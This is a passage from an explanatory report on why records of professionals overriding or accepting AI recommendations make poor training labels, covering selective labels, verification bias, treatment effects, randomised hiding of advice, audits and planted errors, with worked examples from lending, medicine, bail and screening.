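| **Refuse** | Approve | Override | Yes |
| **Refuse** | Refuse | Acceptance | No |

The bank can therefore use outcomes to check only some overrides and some acceptances. When the AI is too strict, deference leaves more of its mistakes undetected. Each time an officer defers to a mistaken refusal, the bank doesn't make the loan, so it never sees the repayment that would have revealed the mistake.

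D'Amour also points out that the two kinds of error hurt different people. When a lender approves someone who defaults, it loses money and can see the error. Refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant, and nobody can see that error.

### The mortgage example

Tempest-Walters illustrates his original framework with an invented case with this gap. An AI recommends refusing a mortgage to a 45-year-old with a low credit score. The applicant's medical bankruptcy ended 28 months ago, and they have made every payment since. Mortgage advisers override 68% of the AI's refusals in cases like this, approving 340 applicants. Of these, 2.8% default, compared with 3.6% across all the lender's mortgages. The system then treats these refusals as unreliable and prompts advisers to look again at how applicants have recovered.

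If 340 approvals are 68% of the total, there were 500 applicants, and advisers accepted the AI's refusal for the other 160. Nobody will ever know how many of those 160 would have defaulted. The default rate for the whole group depends on what we assume about them:

| Assumption about the 160 refused applicants | Default rate among all 500 |
|---|---|
| **None would have defaulted** | 1.9% |
| **They would have defaulted as often as those approved (2.8%)** | 2.8% |
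| **They would have defaulted twice as often (5.6%)** | 3.7% |
| **All would have defaulted** | 33.9% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the lender's records don't rule them out. The third row is quite plausible, because advisers presumably approved the applicants who looked safest. If the rest were even twice as risky as those applicants, the whole group would be slightly worse than the lender's average.

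The comparison is also weak for the 340 applicants whose outcomes the lender did see. Their 2.8% default rate comes from only nine or ten defaults. Chance alone would typically shift that rate by about 0.9 percentage points, more than the gap between 2.8% and 3.6%.

The example does suggest that advisers could pick out 340 applicants from this group who mostly repaid. That is a good reason to ask advisers to look at such cases carefully, as the system's message does, but not to retrain the AI to approve everyone with the same pattern, since the AI may not have the information the advisers used. Tempest-Walters also proposed giving engineers these records as training data, with outcomes "when available", and the missing 160 could cause the most harm there.

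His two-part definition of failure makes the gap harder to notice, because a loan the bank never made can't have a bad outcome. None of the 160 accepted refusals would count as failures, even if every one of those applicants would have repaid.

### Patients whom doctors don't test

Long before this problem got its current name, medical researchers knew it as *verification bias*. A test looks more or less accurate than it is because doctors confirm the diagnosis in only some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) traces the idea to work that includes a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes.

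Suppose an AI reads scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. It flags 80 of the patients with cancer and 90 of the 900 without it. Doctors biopsy everyone the AI flagged and one in ten of the patients it cleared.

| | All patients | Patients with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers the AI flagged** | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 82 (98%) |
| **Healthy patients the AI cleared** | 810 of 900 (90%) | 81 of 171 (47%) |

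In the biopsy results, the AI seems to miss almost no cancers, because doctors rarely biopsy the patients it clears. Its false alarm rate also seems far too high, because most of the healthy patients it clears never have a biopsy. The hospital could correct both figures by counting each biopsy of a cleared patient ten times, but only if doctors had chosen those patients at random. In practice, they would choose patients with a lump or a family history of cancer.

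When test results are missing, some developers treat the untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024) warn in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that this can build unequal testing into a model. For instance, doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained this way could underestimate women's risk and recommend even fewer tests for them. Chang and Wiens's method estimates the missing results instead, but it can't learn about types of patients whom doctors never test.

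A model trained only on tested patients can even do worse than chance on untested ones. Schubert and colleagues trained three models to predict which emergency patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The training data came from patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter, and the models' AUC among such patients was between 0.74 and 0.77. Schubert and colleagues then applied the models to patients who had no such examination and checked whether the scores predicted deaths and other serious cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUC was between 0.38 and 0.48, where 0.5 is chance.

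Their explanation is that some heart conditions, such as unstable angina, can leave the ECG looking normal. Doctors examine a patient with a normal ECG mainly when something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. The invented figures below show the effect for a condition that is equally common in patients with normal and abnormal ECGs. Doctors examine 80% of patients with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, they examine 80% of patients who have the condition and 4% of those who don't.

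| | Abnormal ECG | Normal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| **All patients with the condition** | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| **Examined patients with the condition** | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 78 (51%) |
| **Unexamined patients with the condition** | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 922 (1%) |

A model trained on the examined patients would learn that a normal ECG is a danger sign, although it is reassuring among the unexamined patients.

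Schubert and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on patients in Chongqing and applied them to the unexamined patients in the first hospital. With the unstable angina model, the rate of cardiac events fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring tenth of patients to 5.7% in the highest. A model trained on sudden complete blockages, which show up more clearly on an ECG, worked as intended, and the rate rose from 2.7% to 30.5%. Cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for the missing diagnoses, because doctors may have left some patients unexamined who were too frail for the procedure, and those patients would often do badly for other reasons.

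A hospital that used such a model would have trouble detecting the fault from its override log. When a doctor overrides an all-clear and orders the examination, the hospital learns whether the model was wrong, but if she accepts it, no examination takes place and the model's mistake may never be discovered.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

Even when every case has a recorded outcome, that outcome can lead to the wrong conclusion, because the decision may have changed it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this an *intervention effect* and distinguishes it from selective labels.

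Suppose an AI warns doctors about 100 patients at risk of sepsis. Without treatment, 40% of them would deteriorate, and early treatment cuts this to 10%. Doctors accept 80 of the warnings and treat those patients, but override the other 20.

| | Patients | Deteriorated | Warnings that look correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning accepted, patient treated** | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| **Warning overridden, patient not treated** | 20 | 8 | 40% |

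The warnings were equally good in both groups. But a developer who labelled each warning by what happened next would conclude that doctors mostly accept false alarms and override accurate warnings. The developer would count the warnings for the 24 patients whom treatment saved from deteriorating as errors by the AI.

The effect of treatment on outcomes is easier to overlook than selective labels. A bank can see that a refused applicant has no repayment record, but a patient who recovers after treatment has a complete record that looks like a false alarm. Tempest-Walters originally proposed to recalibrate his system's criteria if experts accepted an output in a high-risk case and nothing bad followed. That could lower the risk rating of cases in which prompt treatment worked.

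De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, describe the same difficulty in child welfare. A social worker's visit may reduce the danger to a child enough that the child can stay at home. If the hotline's model predicts removal from home, a call that led to a successful visit will look like one that didn't need investigating. Doctors can create the same confusion when they override a drug warning and then prevent the injury by monitoring the patient closely.

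### Ranges instead of single answers

The most cautious way to handle selective labels is to report a range, as in the mortgage example. This requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing, but the range can be too wide to be useful. For the mortgages, it spans 32 percentage points because 32% of the applicants have no outcome. D'Amour explains that when we compare an AI working alone with human loan officers, the width depends on how often the AI would approve applicants whom the officers refused. The comparison is therefore least precise for an AI that would greatly expand lending.

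A lender can narrow the range by assuming something about the missing cases. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops a general framework for this and gives ranges under different restrictions on how the selection works. If the lender assumes that refused applicants were between one and five times as likely to default as approved ones, the default rate for all 500 would be between 2.8% and 6.4%. But the lender can't justify the factor of five from the records, so it would have to defend it on other grounds.

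The bank can sometimes compare two algorithms even when some outcomes are missing. If both would refuse the same applicant, they are either both right or both wrong, so that applicant can't affect which one makes fewer errors. Only the cases where they disagree matter, and the bank may have outcomes for most of those.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply similar reasoning to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. An algorithm is on the *frontier* if no alternative improves accuracy for either of two groups, or fairness, without worsening another of these. To test an existing algorithm, they fill in every missing outcome with whatever would make that algorithm's decision correct. If an alternative is still more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, it is better whatever the missing outcomes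 would have been. The result covers yes-or-no outcomes and one measure of fairness, and they are still working on applications to real data.

They can locate the frontier exactly only under two further assumptions. Among people with the same recorded information, those whose outcomes are observed must be as risky as those whose outcomes are not. Every type of person must also have a reasonable chance of having their outcome observed. A lender that had approved one in five applicants of a certain type could then count each approved applicant of that type five times.

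Both assumptions often fail. The judge in the bail example used information that wasn't on file. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that New Hampshire can deny release to people arrested for murder, and weighting can't supply outcomes for a group that judges never release. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weighting patients by their ECGs alone didn't stop the model from learning the reversed pattern. Weighting helped when it also used the information that had led doctors to test, but a real developer wouldn't have all of that information.

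### Strict and lenient decision-makers

An applicant whom one adviser refused might have got a loan from a more lenient colleague. If advisers receive similar applicants, the lenient adviser's outcomes can be used to estimate some of those missing from the strict adviser's files. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used this idea to compare algorithms with bail judges. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to select the riskiest for detention until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results with that judge's.

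Suppose the lender had assigned the 500 mortgage applicants at random to two advisers, with results that roughly match the original figures:

| | Applicants | Approved | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict adviser** | 250 | 125 | 2 |
| **Lenient adviser** | 250 | 215 | 8 |

Only 35 of the lenient adviser's 250 applicants have no outcome, so the default rate for her applicants is between 3.2%, if none of the 35 would have defaulted, and 17.2%, if all of them would have. Because the assignment was random, roughly the same range should apply to all 500. This range is less than half as wide as the original, and it excludes the 2.8% that made the group look safe.

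The lender could extrapolate to get a single figure. The lenient adviser approved 90 more applicants than the strict one and had six more defaults, a default rate of 6.7% for the extra approvals. If the last 35 applicants were equally risky, the rate for the whole group would be about 4.1%, which is above the lender's average. But the last 35 could easily be riskier, since even the lenient adviser refused them, and six defaults is a very small number to extrapolate from.

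Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, put this approach on a firmer footing by treating the assigned decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*. This is something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. It has to meet three conditions:

- Decision-makers differ in how often they make the decision that reveals the outcome.
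- Among people with the same recorded information, the assignment has nothing to do with how risky they are.
- The decision-maker affects the recorded outcome only through the decision. An adviser who also coached her borrowers on managing their debts would break this condition.

Even then, the data usually give only a range. With two advisers, Chen and colleagues' formula for an exact answer amounts to:

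default rate = (difference in defaults per applicant) / (difference in approvals per applicant)

For the mortgages, this is (8/250 − 2/250) / (215/250 − 125/250), or 6.7%, which is again the default rate for the extra 90 approvals. It applies to all applicants only if an applicant's riskiness is unrelated to how much their chance of approval depends on the adviser. That assumption is clearly wrong here, because both advisers would approve the safest applicants. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for most purposes and derive ranges that don't need it.

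Comparing decision-makers can also mislead if they differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a hypothetical example in which judges decide whether people are liable for negligence. One judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable. For another judge, the rates are 55% and 45%. With 600 negligent and 400 careful people, the first judge finds 59% liable overall and the second 51%, so the first looks a little stricter. But she wrongly holds 20 careful people liable, compared with the second judge's 180. A researcher who assumed the judges were equally skilled and differed only in strictness would misread the data.

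Deference undermines this remedy too. If every adviser follows the same AI, their approval rates converge, and there may be no lenient adviser left to supply the missing outcomes.

### Borrowing labels from experts who agree

In a 2018 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes where experts nearly always make the same decision. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions. They then treat the experts' judgment as the true label in cases where the model gives less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome. The method works only if agreement among experts is a sign that they are right.

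They tested it on 83,311 referrals to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Adding the borrowed labels made little difference to the model's overall performance, because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to screen out. In a partly simulated version, where staff confidently and correctly ruled out many more cases, the labels greatly improved predictions for the cases without outcomes.

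The referrals date from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its risk tool, so the staff couldn't have agreed by deferring to it. In a workplace that already uses AI, staff might agree only because they defer to the AI. If an AI wrongly recommends refusing a certain type of applicant and 98% of advisers go along with it, the method would label those applicants as people who would have defaulted, and those wrong labels would become the ground truth for the next AI.

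The 2021 paper acknowledges that experts may agree because they share mistaken beliefs or biases, and that the data alone can't show whether they do. To check whether the apparent agreement comes from only one or two experts, it tests how much the predictions change when each expert's decisions are given more weight. This check wouldn't detect deference to a shared AI, because the same advice would have influenced all the experts.

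### Comparing decisions with and without AI

If an organisation shows the AI's advice in a random half of cases, it can learn whether the advice improves people's decisions, even though many outcomes are still missing. D'Amour explains this result, which comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues.

To see why, imagine that a bank randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two equal groups:

| | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid |
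|---|---|---|---|
| **Officers without AI** | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| **Officers with AI** | 720 | 30 | 690 |

Random assignment means that about the same number of people in each group would have defaulted if they had got a loan. The officers with AI approved five fewer of these people, so they must have refused about five more. They also approved 25 more people who repaid, so they wrongly refused about 25 fewer. The bank can therefore estimate the difference in wrongful refusals between the two groups of officers, even though it never learns the total for either.

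The comparison assumes that AI advice affects the outcome only through the officer's decision. It also measures the officers and the AI together. D'Amour notes that the same trial can give only a range for how the AI would perform alone, and it can't show which individual overrides were right.

### Whether overrides improved results

Bail decisions provide the most detailed evidence on whether overrides help. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their analysis had to deal with missing outcomes and with differences in how cautious judges are. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had picked the 80% to release. This test measures only how well a judge can tell which defendants are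 risky, so a judge who simply preferred to release more people than the algorithm recommended would do neither better nor worse on it.

The court had no outcomes for defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues estimated these outcomes from other judges' results, since the court assigned cases almost at random and some judges released many more defendants than others. Their method does not require judges to be equally skilled. The results were similar when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used ranges for everyone else.

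On average, overrides increased misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. If a developer had labeled these judges' overrides as algorithm failures and used those labels, the next algorithm would probably have been worse.

The better judges' overrides would have been much more useful, but they were hard to identify from the log. Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges also had similar levels of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

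The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to overreact to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct rates didn't detectably improve.

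Overrides also seem to have made hiring worse. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found, according to Angelova and colleagues, that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires overall. Employers don't see how rejected candidates would have performed, but they can compare different managers' hires. This is a fair test of overrides only if the managers had similar applicants, because a manager with a weak or unusual pool might both override more often and hire worse people. The finding also doesn't show that each override by these managers was a mistake.

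The medical evidence that Angelova and colleagues cite is more mixed. One study found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't apply.

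Sales forecasting avoids most of these difficulties, because the company sees the outcome whether or not a planner changes the forecast. If the software predicts sales of 1,000, a planner raises this to 1,200, and the company sells 1,150, the planner was closer. The company can also compare the forecasts that planners accepted with actual sales.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Planners' changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Perhaps planners made large changes when they knew something important and small ones out of habit. Planners were also too optimistic, and raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

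Even here, the decision can affect the outcome. If a planner cuts a forecast from 1,000 to 700 and the company stocks only 700 items, it can't sell more than that. The planner's forecast will look perfect, even if customers wanted 1,000.

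## Collecting records that can serve as labels

An organisation that wants to use overrides as labels needs records that separate agreement from deference, and a way to check the cases in which nobody objected to the AI. This takes extra work, so most organisations would do it for only a sample of cases.

### Recording an opinion before the AI's

In everyday work, an organisation could ask experts for their opinion before showing them the AI's, as Hedman and colleagues did in their experiment, and store it alongside the AI's output and the final decision. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend this for thyroid scans. They advise counting both the correct answers that doctors abandon and the wrong ones they correct after seeing the AI's output.

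Average accuracy doesn't show how many decisions the AI changed for better or for worse. Li and Wang describe an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% afterwards. The AI may have changed almost nobody's mind, or it may have misled people about as often as it helped them.

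Asking people for their judgment again after each part of the AI's output can also show which part changed their minds. In the X-ray study by Rainey and colleagues, accuracy on examinations that showed a problem fell from about 63% to 59% after participants saw the AI's heatmap, then rose to 70% after they saw its diagnosis.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, measured how informative an independent opinion is. They asked 198 online participants whether each of 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. An AI model had been unsure about all 80, and its best guess was right for half of them. When participants saw nothing from the model, they agreed with it on 69.6% of the images it had got right and 44.9% of those it had got wrong.

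Independent agreement is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model is right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and its users agree with it at these rates. If a user independently agrees with an output, the chance that it is right rises to 93%. If the user disagrees, the chance that it is wrong rises from 10% to 17%, so a developer who labelled every disagreement as a failure would be mistaken five times out of six. Specialists looking at clearer images would probably do better, but they might still struggle with the same cases as the AI.

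Showing participants the model's prediction raised their agreement with it by 8 percentage points on average. Their accuracy fell by 8.7 points on images the model had got wrong and rose by 5.1 points on images it had got right, so their agreement became weaker evidence that the model was right.

Participants were most accurate when the software told them the AI was unsure but hid its guess. They were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they had no information about the AI. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they expected a difficult image. The researchers don't expect the result to hold in every setting, but where it does, an organisation could get both better decisions and independent opinions.

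Collecting a first opinion mainly requires the professional's time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how German breast cancer screening collects some of these opinions with little extra time. When the AI rates a mammogram as highly suspicious, the software hides the rating while the radiologist reads the image. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious, the software shows an alert with the worrying area marked, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the alert.

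Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists used the software for 260,739 women. The AI rated 3,959 of their mammograms as highly suspicious:

| What the radiologist did | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| **Was already suspicious, so no alert appeared** | 1,726 |
| **Accepted the alert** | 1,077 |
| **Rejected the alert** | 1,156 |

This log shows that about 62% of the 2,803 acceptances were independent agreement, whereas an ordinary log would show only the total. Radiologists had to deal with an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. It is harder to tell how many rejected alerts were wrong, because a woman had further tests only if at least one radiologist was suspicious.

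The main objection to asking for a first opinion is that people may take less care over it when they know the AI's answer is coming. These opinions may also get worse over the years if relying on AI erodes people's skills, as Gaube and colleagues warn.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

A trial that randomly hides the AI's recommendations can measure deference as well as the effect on decisions, provided the software still records the hidden recommendations. If professionals match the recommendation more often when they can see it, the difference in match rates measures how much it influences them.

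*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and machine* (2026) calls it the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. The tool recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases a defendant without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of the cases.

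| Tool's recommendation | Judge disagreed when it was hidden | Judge disagreed when it was shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash bail** | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| **Signature bond** | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| **All cases** | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation 69.9% of the time when the recommendation was hidden and 75.5% when it was shown. Most of the matches with a visible recommendation would therefore have happened anyway. Showing the recommendation accounts for about 7% of them (5.6 points out of 75.5), although chance means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. This is a net figure, so any cases where seeing the recommendation led the judge to decide against it would cancel out an equal number where seeing it led the judge to follow it.

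Seeing the tool's recommendations didn't detectably improve the judge's accuracy. Following the tool in every case would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, mostly because the tool recommended cash bail too often. So this judge's overrides must have helped on balance, unlike those of most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. The two results are hard to compare directly because Angelova and colleagues gave judges no credit for leniency alone.

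Hiding recommendations gives the organisation a steady supply of decisions that the AI's advice hasn't influenced. The organisation can use these to score the AI without incorporation bias, or to train the next model. However, hiding recommendations doesn't show which individual acceptances were deference.

The choice of cases to hide has to be random. In the German study, radiologists decided for themselves when to use the AI software. The AI classified 59.4% of the mammograms they read with it as clearly normal, compared with 53.3% of those they read without it. The two groups of mammograms therefore differed from the start, and Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust for this statistically.

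In the Nairobi study of AI Consult, Penda randomly assigned clinicians instead of cases. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 35–40% of visits in both groups initially ended with an unresolved red response. After technical fixes and coaching, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 40% among those without it.

Clinicians with the tool also learned from it. The share of their visits with a red first response fell from 45% to 35%, while the share for colleagues without it stayed between 45% and 50%. If Penda had hidden the tool in random visits instead, clinicians would have applied what they had learned to the visits without it, and the tool would have seemed less useful than it was.

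*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) raises the more general objection that the share of cases in which people see advice may change how they respond to it. The single judge in the Dane County trial saw the tool's advice in only half of the cases, and might have ignored it to keep decisions consistent. In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows the tool's advice only after seeing it in more than a certain share of past cases. If that threshold were 60%, a trial that showed the advice in half of the cases would detect no deference, even though the judge would defer completely once the court showed the advice in every case.

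Hiding the advice in only 5% of cases would keep conditions close to normal, but a useful estimate would take much longer. With 1,000 cases, the advice would be hidden in 50, and an agreement rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, the margin would be about 4 points. An organisation could also show the advice to some professionals in half of their cases and to others in nearly all, then check whether the two groups respond differently.

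A hospital may find it hard to justify hiding an AI's advice once there is good evidence that the AI helps patients. It can avoid this problem by running the AI silently before launch. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a run for Google's mammography AI, which covered 9,266 cases at 12 National Health Service sites. Data from these sites differed enough from the earlier test data that the team needed to recalibrate the AI's thresholds. A silent run can reveal such problems while radiologists' readings are still independent, but it can't show how much they will defer to the AI later.

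### Auditing overrides and acceptances

An audit is the best way to estimate how often the AI is wrong. The organisation picks overrides and acceptances at random and sends them for *blinded adjudication*, in which experts review each case without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first professional's response. It then compares the experts' answers with the AI's.

Suppose doctors override 13.4% of an AI's recommendations, as in the earlier worked example. The hospital reviews 100 overrides and finds that the AI was wrong in 33 of them. It also reviews 200 acceptances and finds that the AI was wrong in 13, or 6.5%. To estimate the overall error rate, it weights each result by that group's share of all recommendations:

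error rate = (0.134 × 0.33) + (0.866 × 0.065) = 0.044 + 0.056 = 10%

The audit also fills in the four cells missing from the log. With them, the hospital can calculate the 44% catch rate from the earlier example without assuming anything about how deferential its doctors are.

We can calculate the uncertainty in the error rate by adding up the variance from each group:

variance = 0.134² × (0.33 × 0.67)/100 + 0.866² × (0.065 × 0.935)/200 = 0.00004 + 0.00023

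The square root of the total variance is about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3 points either way. The hospital reviewed twice as many acceptances as overrides, but about 85% of the variance still comes from the acceptances because each reviewed acceptance represents far more cases. If the log contains 10,000 recommendations, each reviewed acceptance represents 43 cases and each reviewed override represents 13.

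Audits often skip acceptances, as most of the medication alert studies did. The table shows what happens if the hospital reviews more or fewer cases but finds the same proportions of errors.

| Cases reviewed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| **100 overrides and 200 acceptances** | 10%, give or take 3.2 points |
| **200 overrides and 200 acceptances** | 10%, give or take 3.1 points |
| **100 overrides and 300 acceptances** | 10%, give or take 2.7 points |
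| **300 overrides and no acceptances** | Anywhere from 4% to 91% |

The estimate would narrow noticeably with another 100 acceptances but barely with another 100 overrides. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point would still take about 2,900 reviews. The catch rate is less certain than the error rate because it depends on the 13 errors found among the acceptances. Chance variation in that number alone means the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 62%.

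In Penda's study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits where the tool's last response about treatment was red, and in 34% of those where it was green, meaning the tool raised no concerns. An audit limited to red alerts would have missed the errors in the green visits. For diagnosis, the rates were 46% for red and 21% for green. For the choice of tests, the rates were about the same (29% for red and 31% for green), so the tool's warnings were little help in finding those errors.

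The main objection to audits is that reviewers often disagree. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of Penda's visits, and their kappa for whether there was an error ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the type of error. For treatment, this corresponds to about 61% agreement, compared with about 50% by chance. Random disagreement matters less for comparing two large groups of visits, as Penda did, than for labelling a single case.

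Reviewers' mistakes can also bias an audit. If reviewers wrongly fault 3% of the correct acceptances in the worked example, the estimated error rate rises from 10% to about 12.5%. The hospital could ask a second expert to check the acceptances that the first one faulted, which would add fewer than 20 reviews. The second expert should also check some that the first one passed, to look for missed errors.

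Blinding reviewers to the doctor's decision also takes work, because a patient's record usually reveals it and someone has to cut each file off at the moment of decision. The reviewers may then lack later information that would settle the case. Li and Wang suggest combining blinded adjudication with long-term follow-up of patients, including those who never had surgery.

Language models could make audits much cheaper. In Penda's study, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about whether history-taking contained an error slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other. But its ratings implied that AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 21.5%, while the physicians' ratings implied 12.7%. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, a model from the same company, so GPT-4.1 may have favoured the kinds of decisions AI Consult encouraged.

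### Planting errors in routine work

Reviewers' disagreements matter less when the organisation planted the error itself and so knows the right answer. The experiments on deference planted errors for an hour or so at a time, and airports do something similar every day. Baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb or gun, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener detects the weapon and gives them feedback.

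Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require airports to use threat image projection. Airports calculate each screener's hit rate, the share of planted items that the screener detects. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening. At the airport in the study, the average hit rate was 88%.

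The hit rate is much like a catch rate, except that the software plants a weapon in the image instead of a wrong recommendation. A hospital that planted wrong recommendations could measure its doctors' catch rate directly and use it in the correction formula, but it would still need a separate estimate of the false override rate.

The main objection to planted errors is that they may not resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and the ratings suggested that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. For instance, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. If screeners detected every unrealistic image, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean they detected only 82% of the realistic ones.

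Planting errors can also change how people behave. In another of Raji and Liu's models, people follow a tool less as they see it make more mistakes. Airports plant images continually, partly to make screeners more vigilant. A hospital that planted errors for only one month might measure a higher catch rate than its doctors would sustain afterward.

Planted errors are much harder to justify in live care than in airport screening, where a screener who misses a planted gun lets no real gun onto the plane. A patient could receive a planted overdose if the doctor misses it and the software fails to cancel the order in time. Even if the doctor spots the error, dealing with it takes time she could have spent on patients.

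A safer option is to attach wrong AI results to old scans with known diagnoses and add them to a radiologist's list, so that no current patient depends on the answer. Hospitals can also use simulations like the intensive care study by Festor and colleagues, although doctors may behave differently when they know no patient is at risk.

### Reasons and signs of scrutiny

Asking doctors why they overrode the AI can show whether they thought it was wrong, had run out of time or weren't allowed to prescribe the drug it recommended. One of the most useful questions is whether they knew something that wasn't in the record, because retraining the AI won't fix that gap.

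Giving a reason for each of the 65,616 overrides in the Seoul emergency department would have taken doctors 91 hours, at five seconds per answer. The main objection to asking for reasons is that busy doctors may choose whichever one closes the window fastest, as many did at the Alabama hospital. Asking after a small random share of decisions, including acceptances, would reduce the burden and might produce more careful answers. Reviewers would still have to check whether the doctor was right, because a reason is only her own account.

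Software can also log signs of scrutiny, such as which files a doctor opened and how long she spent on a case. This takes none of her time. If she accepted the AI's reading of a scan without opening the scan, her acceptance can't be an independent judgment.

Reading time is harder to interpret. In the German screening study, the software labelled some mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's list before the radiologist read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, 30 seconds on mammograms without a label, and 99 seconds on those that triggered an alert. They may have read the "normal" mammograms quickly because they were easy, or because the label reassured them. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times without the AI software, so they had no baseline for the 16 seconds. Monitoring can also distort the recorded times, since staff whose managers check them could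 leave cases open for longer.

The study's other results allow a rough check on whether the labels made radiologists less careful. The AI also classified the mammograms in the control group, but the radiologists who read those didn't see the labels.

| | At least one radiologist used the AI software | No radiologist used it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms the AI considered normal** | 154,891 | 107,164 |
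| **Sent to a group of radiologists for discussion** | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| **Cancers found** | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists who saw the labels sent about the same share of these mammograms for discussion, so they evidently didn't accept every "normal" label without looking. But they found fewer cancers in these mammograms, perhaps because some radiologists looked less carefully. The difference could also be due to radiologists' choices about when to use the software, or to chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total.

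Even if the labels caused radiologists to miss some cancers, the software as a whole seems to have helped. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. The screening programme could hide the "normal" labels on a random share of mammograms to find out whether the labels do any harm. Cancers are so rare in this group, though, that a clear answer would require hundreds of thousands of mammograms.
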